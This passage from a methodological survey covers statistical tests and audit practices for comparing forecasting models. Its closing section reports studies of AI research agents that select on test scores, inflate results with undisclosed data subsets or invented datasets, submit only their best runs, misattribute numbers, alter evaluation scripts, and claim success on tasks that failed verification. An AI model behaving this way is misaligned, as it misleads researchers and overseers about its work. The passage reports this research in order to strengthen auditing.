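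To apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the researcher computes the difference in error between the two models on each of n datasets, ranks the differences by absolute size from 1 to n, and adds up the ranks of the datasets where the new model does worse. If the models are equally good, this sum averages n(n + 1)/4. The test assumes that the differences are independent and, if the models are equally good, symmetric around zero. It also assumes that the sizes of the differences are comparable across datasets, which is questionable when the MSE is about 0.01 on one dataset and 3 on another.

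The Friedman test compares k models at once. It ranks them on each of N datasets, averages each model's ranks to get R_j, and computes

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · [ Σ R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4 ]

If all k models are equally good, the Friedman statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, provided there are more than about ten datasets and five models. A significant result indicates that at least some models differ, but doesn't identify which ones. Dau and colleagues recommend following it with pairwise Wilcoxon tests and the Holm correction. With m comparisons, the correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

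All three tests assume that the datasets are independent. Related datasets violate this assumption, because a model that suits ETTh1 will probably also suit ETTm1. Treating horizons as separate datasets is worse, because the four results for one dataset come from almost the same test period. *TimeFilter* (2025) reports a Wilcoxon p-value of 4.66 × 10⁻¹⁰ against the second-best model. This equals 2/2³², the p-value the test gives when one model wins all 32 comparisons, so the paper probably counted each combination of dataset and horizon as an independent case. Eight independent datasets with the same winner would give 0.008, which is still significant but much weaker evidence.

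### The iPatch example

Brigato and colleagues built a model called iPatch to show how these tests work in practice. It extends iTransformer by dividing each series into cycles and applying attention first between series and then between cycles. They compared it with the five tuned models on the 14 datasets.

| Model | Average rank | Average MSE |
|---|---|---|
| iPatch | 3.07 | 0.604 |
| TimeXer | 3.43 | 0.712 |
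| PatchTST | 3.50 | 0.738 |
| TimeMixer | 3.57 | 2,408 |
| iTransformer | 3.71 | 0.570 |
| DLinear | 3.71 | 0.797 |

iPatch has the best average rank and the second-best average MSE, but these results don't establish it as a new state of the art. If the six models were equally good, each would have an expected rank of 3.5, and its average rank over 14 datasets would have a standard deviation of 0.46. iPatch's average rank is less than one standard deviation from 3.5. The Friedman statistic is 1.14 (p = 0.95), so the ranks give no evidence that any of the six models differ.

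Brigato and colleagues then compared the models in pairs with the sign test. Only one pair stood out. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets, which they report as significant with p = 0.05. The exact one-sided value is

(C(14,11) + C(14,12) + C(14,13) + C(14,14)) / 2¹⁴ = (364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 16,384 = 0.029

and the two-sided value is 0.057. The result is significant at the 5% level only if the researcher had ruled out beforehand that iTransformer might be the better model.

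Six models also form 15 pairs. If the 15 comparisons were independent, equally good models would produce at least one result of 11 to 3 or more extreme in about 59% of such studies, though this is only a rough guide because the comparisons share models. Under the Holm correction, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/15 = 0.0033, which requires at least 13 wins out of 14. Comparing iPatch with iTransformer was arguably the obvious choice, since iPatch is a modified iTransformer. If the researchers had named that comparison in advance, they would not have needed to correct for the other 14 comparisons.

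The assumption that the datasets are independent is harder to defend. Four of the 11 wins are on the ETT datasets, which come from only two electricity transformers. Counting each transformer once leaves nine wins out of 12 and a two-sided p-value of 0.15.

iPatch's wins are also small. Ten of the 11 are by less than 0.01 in MSE, while it loses on MotorImagery by 0.443. A Wilcoxon test on the same results gives a p-value between 0.3 and 0.4, because the three losses are among the largest differences. iTransformer has the lower average MSE. So iPatch may well be slightly better on most datasets, but the evidence is considerably weaker than Brigato and colleagues imply when they write "statistically outperforms".

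### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test compares two forecasts of the same series. Let d(t) be the first model's loss on test window t minus the second model's loss on that window, and let d̄ be the average over N windows. The statistic is

DM = d̄ / √[ (γ₀ + 2 · Σ γₖ) / N ]

where γ₀ is the variance of d(t), γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to H − 1. If the two forecasts are equally accurate on average, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution in long test periods, so an absolute value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

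The covariances are essential on these benchmarks because overlapping windows are strongly dependent, as *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026) points out. For example, the gap between FEDformer and PatchTST on the full ETTh2 test set is 0.008. If d(t) had a standard deviation of 0.05 (an invented figure), treating the 2,545 windows as independent would give a standard error of 0.001 and a statistic of about 8, which would appear highly significant. With the 7.6 effective windows estimated earlier, the standard error would be 0.018 and the statistic 0.44.

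The normal approximation is also poor with so few effective windows, and estimating 335 covariances from one test period is unreliable. The block comparison described for ETTh2 is easier to carry out and check. The Diebold–Mariano test is better suited to short horizons and long test periods.

The test assumes that the average difference and the covariances stay the same throughout the period. This is doubtful for ETTh2, because PatchTST's error rises sharply in the last weeks of the test period. The test also treats the forecasts as fixed, so a significant result is evidence only that one set of forecasts was better, and retraining with another seed could change the result. To support a claim about the architecture, the researcher should average each model's loss over several seeds before computing d(t).

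### Significant, useful and equal

A statistically significant gap can be too small to be useful. On AustraliaRainfall, iPatch has an MSE of 0.8489 and iTransformer has 0.8493. The sign test counts this as a full win, but a 0.05% improvement would not justify replacing a working model. With enough independent data, even a gap this small would become significant.

Whether a larger gap is useful depends on what the forecast is for. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto give the example of a model designed to smooth over a few isolated outliers. Its MSE rises, but an energy supply planner may prefer its steadier forecast of the trend. They recommend looking at how errors are distributed over individual windows and how well the forecasts support the decision that depends on them.

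The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof that two models are equal. The Friedman p-value of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that the six models are equally good. With 14 datasets, the test can easily miss moderate differences, and it does not account for how large the differences on MotorImagery are.

A confidence interval helps distinguish a non-significant difference from evidence that two methods perform equally well. In a second comparison, *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* reports a root mean squared error 0.99 cycles higher for normalised inputs than for raw inputs, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 2.19. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant. It also includes two cycles, so if a difference of that size matters to the engines' maintainers, the results do not show that the inputs are equally good. If only differences above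 three cycles mattered, the interval would support treating the inputs as equal in practice. The researcher therefore has to decide how large a difference would matter before running the comparison, preferably in units that users of the forecasts understand.

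## Running and auditing a comparison

Suppose a researcher has built a convolutional forecasting network whose new parts are a gate that weights the inputs and a separate branch for seasonal patterns. The researcher wants to know whether the network beats existing models and whether each new part helps.

### A study of 1,440 runs

The baselines are DLinear, a plain TCN and PatchTST. One ablation replaces the gate with a plain layer of the same size, and the other removes the seasonal branch. With four datasets (ETTh1, ETTh2, Weather and Exchange) and two horizons (96 and 336 steps), the six models fill 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 cells. Each cell gets 20 search trials and 10 final seeds:

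48 × 20 + 48 × 10 = 960 + 480 = 1,440 runs

The study's 1,440 runs take one day on a single graphics card for every minute of average run time. At the 81 seconds per epoch that Tian and colleagues measured on ETTh1, a ten-epoch run would take 13.5 minutes and the study about two weeks. Runs would take longer on Weather and less time on Exchange. Persistence, seasonal naive and ridge regression also belong in the table, but they add little computing time and need no seeds.

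If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.006, ten seeds per model give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.0075.

### What to cut first

| Cut | Runs saved | Cost in evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Search at horizon 336 only and reuse the settings at 96 | 480 | Settings may suit horizon 96 less well |
| Start the ablations from the full model's settings and search only where validation error rises | Up to 320 | Little, since a search could only make the removed part look less useful |
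| 10 trials instead of 20 | 480 | Errors about 0.003 higher if configurations have a standard deviation of 0.01 |
| 5 seeds instead of 10 | 240 | The detectable gap grows from 0.0075 to about 0.011 |
| One horizon instead of two | 720 | Nothing is known about the other horizon |
| One dataset fewer | 360 | The claim covers less ground |
| One baseline fewer | 240 | One explanation for the lead stays untested |

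The first two cuts seem the most worthwhile, and together they can reduce the study to 800 runs. Next, the researcher can use fewer seeds on Weather if pilot runs there vary as little as they usually do. After that, the researcher can halve the trials for every model, and should cut baselines only after all of these.

Running each baseline at its published settings and searching hyperparameters only for the proposed model and its ablations brings back hidden tuning. This is the most tempting way to reduce the number of runs because it saves 480 of them.

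### The order of decisions

The researcher should settle everything that a test score could influence before computing one.

1. Fix the question and the smallest gap that would matter. Here the question is whether the proposed model beats the baseline with the lowest validation error at horizon 336, by at least 0.005.
2. Fix the data files, the split, the scaling and the test windows.
3. Fix the metric and the test. Here they are MSE and a t-test over the seeds on each dataset, with the Holm correction for four tests.
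4. Fix each model's search space, the stopping rule, the seed numbers and the treatment of failed runs.
5. Search, using validation data only.
6. Freeze the chosen settings in configuration files.
7. Train all 480 final networks and save their weights.
8. Load the test data, forecast every test window and compute all the errors with one script.

Steps 5 to 7 can run on a copy of each dataset with the test period removed. For ETTh1, the copy ends at hour 11,520. This prevents coding mistakes from leaking test data and training loops from printing the test error after every epoch.

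*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) followed a similar order. The researchers recorded a hash of their plan, a short code that changes if anyone edits the plan. They logged an amendment on handling the blind test data about five hours before opening them. Depositing the hash publicly would let outsiders check the date without relying on the researchers' logs.

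Because the ETT test data are public, using the test set only once restricts just the choices made in this study. If the final script has a bug, the researcher can fix it, score every model again and publish both sets of forecast errors.

### The results table

Suppose the study produces these invented MSEs at horizon 336, each the average of ten seeds.

| Dataset | DLinear | TCN | PatchTST | Proposed model | Plain layer instead of gate | No seasonal branch |
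|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.441 | 0.436 | 0.431 | 0.424 | 0.425 | 0.433 |
| ETTh2 | 0.372 | 0.351 | 0.340 | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.341 |
| Weather | 0.262 | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
| Exchange | 0.309 | 0.321 | 0.312 | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.312 |

PatchTST had the lowest validation error of the three baselines on every dataset, so the planned test compares the proposed model with PatchTST. On Weather, the proposed model's lead of 0.002 is highly statistically significant, given a standard deviation of 0.001 between seeds, but it is below the plan's 0.005 threshold for a difference that matters.

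On ETTh1 the lead is 0.007 and the standard deviation is 0.006, which gives p = 0.018. This is the second-smallest of four p-values, so it would have to be below 0.0167 to be significant under the Holm correction, and it narrowly misses. Without a written plan, a researcher could easily drop the correction at this point or make horizon 96 the main result.

In the ablations, removing the seasonal branch raises the error on ETTh1 by 0.009, with a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.015, while replacing the gate barely changes it on any dataset. On Exchange, persistence has an error of 0.305 and beats every network, as expected.

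The paper can therefore report that the seasonal branch helps on ETTh1, that the gate does no better than a plain layer, and that the study did not establish a meaningful lead over PatchTST. These intervals cover only variation between seeds, so the ETTh1 result also needs the comparison over separate blocks of the test period. Four datasets are too few for a general claim, since even winning on all four gives a sign-test p-value of 0.125.

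### What to publish

The central document is a log with one row for each of the 1,440 runs. Each row gives the model, dataset, horizon, settings, seed, stopping epoch, validation error, running time and code version. Rows for the final runs also give the test error. *ProbeAudit* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose experiments, argues for such a log because readers cannot tell from a record of only the winning choice whether evidence or luck led to it.

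Failed runs should stay in the log. If one of PatchTST's ten runs on Exchange diverges, replacing it with an eleventh seed without saying so makes PatchTST look more stable than it is. But if the diverged run has an error in the thousands, including it makes the average useless. The paper can give the average of the other nine runs and report the failure next to it.

The researcher should also publish the code, the configuration files and, if possible, the forecasts themselves. One ETTh1 run at horizon 336 produces 2,545 × 336 × 7 forecast values, or about 24 MB. All 480 final runs take up about 27 GB, most of it for Weather.

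Saved forecasts make an audit much easier. For the index-futures study, a separate AI agent wrote its own scoring code and recomputed every headline table from the saved forecasts. Its results differed from the main error tables by around 10⁻¹⁴. The agent also reran the models on about 250 forecast dates each, and the largest difference for TimesFM was 6 × 10⁻⁹. The researchers state that this audit was neither human peer review nor a full reproduction.

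### Model cards, checklists and a common budget

The standard form that Moretti and colleagues propose for reporting design choices is a one-page forecasting model card with five parts:

- **Setting:** the input window, the handling of missing values, and whether the model can forecast series it was not trained on.
- **Configuration:** whether the parameters are global, local or hybrid, and which ones the series share.
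- **Preprocessing and inputs:** the scaling and other transformations in training and use, and any covariates.
- **Processing along time:** the layers used, and how computing time and memory grow with the length of the series.
- **Processing across series:** the layers used, whether they rely on a graph, and how the cost grows with the number of series.

In the invented study, filling in one card per column would take perhaps an hour or two. This would reveal unequal inputs but not unequal tuning, because the card describes a model and has no field for trials, seeds or the rule used to choose the settings.

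*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents a checklist of 32 items in eight modules, which 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. The items include how researchers selected and tuned the reported models, why the baselines are appropriate, how they prevented leakage and estimated uncertainty, and a script that reproduces every result. The checklist is for science that uses machine learning as evidence, such as studies that predict people's life outcomes. Papers that propose new methods are outside its scope, though Kapoor and colleagues think parts of it could help there too.

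Checklists seem to increase the sharing of code and data. About half of the papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2018 came with both. The next year, when the conference introduced a checklist that recommended including them, over 75% did. Promises to share later are much less reliable. For 93% of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors offered data on request, they did not provide the data.

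Even shared code may not run. Two editors of a journal issue on a prediction challenge spent 13 months trying to reproduce the issue's 12 papers and succeeded with seven.

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) builds an equal tuning budget into the experiment. Its benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, measures how much forecasts deteriorate when the input sensors drift, freeze or drop out. Every trained combination of dataset, architecture and robustness method gets up to 40 random configurations from a grid, at most 200 epochs and early stopping. Configurations are selected only by their error on clean validation data, so a model cannot gain from settings chosen for the faults in the test.

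The main results use one seed, but Windmann and colleagues repeated both the search and the training with two more, so the repeats also capture chance variation in the search. Some rankings changed, but the architecture with the lowest clean MSE on each dataset stayed the same. Giving every model 96 hours of history is less fair, because it probably handicaps DLinear on Traffic.

### Auditing a finished paper

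A reader can find some mistakes with a calculator. The mean of the forecast errors at the four horizons should match the published average, and two models should not have identical errors throughout a dataset. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) mentions another check, the GRIM test from psychology, which finds averages that are impossible for the sample size. For example, the UCR dataset Beef has 30 test series, so one run can have an accuracy of 83.3% or 86.7% but not 85.0%. A reported 85.0% must come from averaging several runs or using different test data.

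Most other checks need the code.

| Discrepancy | Where to look | What a rerun can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate set per dataset for the proposed model but not for the baselines | Run scripts | Whether the lead survives an equal search |
| Different lookback windows, covariates or losses | Run scripts, data loader | How much of the lead each one explains |
| Scaling computed on the whole recording, or an incomplete test batch dropped | Data loader | The corrected errors |
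| Test error decides which weights to keep | Training loop | The errors under validation-based selection |
| Several seeds in the paper but one in the script | Run scripts | The spread between seeds, but not which runs the paper used |
| Test series in a model's pretraining data | Paper, appendix and code of the pretrained model | Usually nothing, because pretraining again takes too much computing |
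| Unlogged trials, abandoned designs and omitted datasets | Nowhere | Nothing |

Overlap between pretraining and evaluation data can take effort to find. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of TimesFM, which had apparently trained on an hourly traffic dataset that was also in its reported evaluation.

An auditor who reruns the code should expect a slightly different error. If the error has a standard deviation of σ across runs and the paper reports the average of n runs, the difference between that average and one rerun has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/n). With σ = 0.006 and a single published run, this is 0.0085, so a rerun that comes out 0.010 worse is weak evidence against the published result.

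Reruns can reveal that a paper reported only its best seed. Suppose the auditor runs the proposed model with ten new seeds in each of its eight cells. If the paper reported an ordinary single run, its error in a given cell would be lower than in all ten reruns with probability 1/11. If it reported the best of five runs, the probability would be 5/15, because each of the 15 runs is equally likely to have the lowest error. If the cells are independent, about 3% of papers reporting single runs would have a lower error than all ten reruns in three or more of the eight cells by chance. That result would be a reason to ask for the logs, though different software or hardware could also cause it.

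Rerunning the experiments cannot show how many versions of the gate the researcher tried before settling on one. An unusual value, such as a learning rate of 0.00073 on one dataset, suggests that the researcher searched for it, but not how many values they tried. A published log helps only if it is complete, and outsiders cannot verify that unless someone other than the researcher ran the experiments.

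### Experiments run by AI agents

AI agents can now carry out a whole machine-learning study, from idea to written paper. They try many more versions than a person would, so selecting the best one can bias the comparison more.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both had to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, a task invented for the study that the underlying language models could not have memorised.

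Researchers tested whether test scores influenced what the systems reported. From each of 20 research projects, they picked five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on validation data had the worst test score. Each system chose among the candidates ten times per project with both the original and the reversed scores. If a system ignored test scores, its choices would not change.

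| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly selected on test data, partly because their design gives the test results to the step that picks the best experiment. A better language model would not necessarily fix this.

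In another experiment, Luo and colleagues mislabeled some of the data so that even the correct rule would score only 80% or 70% on the test set. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. In these runs it had used a subset of the data or made up its own dataset, which the finished papers sometimes did not disclose. It had not trained on the test data.

The clearest case of reporting only the best run comes from InnovationEval, in which agents try to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the agents' best efforts reached 15% of the human method's gain. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement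 remained after the evaluators removed the out-of-scope selection.

Selecting on test data can inflate reported results. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on Kaggle competitions in which choosing an agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap partly to overfitting from repeated use of the validation data.

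It is less clear whether agents badly overfit validation data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) investigates how much information about the validation set ends up in an agent's final strategy. Choosing one of 20 configurations can add at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of this information, which can cause only a little overfitting if the validation set is large. Thousands of code changes could add far more, unless the final strategy can be described briefly.

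Agents also misattribute real numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined papers by nine agents on 15 open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 submissions had passed an integrity check by a language model. In a sample of 256 numerical claims, about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from another experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed values. OpenAI's astra-6 failed none of the checks for traceable numbers, while several other agents failed more than half.

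Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code of AI-run studies. They tested whether a language model could detect four kinds of flaw, using 200 projects for each kind, half of them flawed. Its accuracy was 51% with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% with the logs and code. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a given flaw, checking 100 papers for it this way would flag about eight flawed papers and 27 sound ones, so a person would have to check every flagged paper.

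Other remedies restrict the agent while it works. *AutoSOTA* (2026), a system that tries to improve published models, forbids changes to the metrics, evaluation scripts and datasets, after its developers found that such changes were more common than they had expected. *NeoResearch* (2026), which designs forecasting networks, uses no test data in its research decisions.

Instructions alone are weak protection against an agent misreporting results or using the test data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. Its claims matched the verified results only when the surrounding program enforced the checks. For a study on ETT, the researcher can give the agent only the data up to the end of the validation period and run the final scoring script on a separate machine. The agent may still have learned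 published ETT results during its training, so a test period recorded after that training would be safer.
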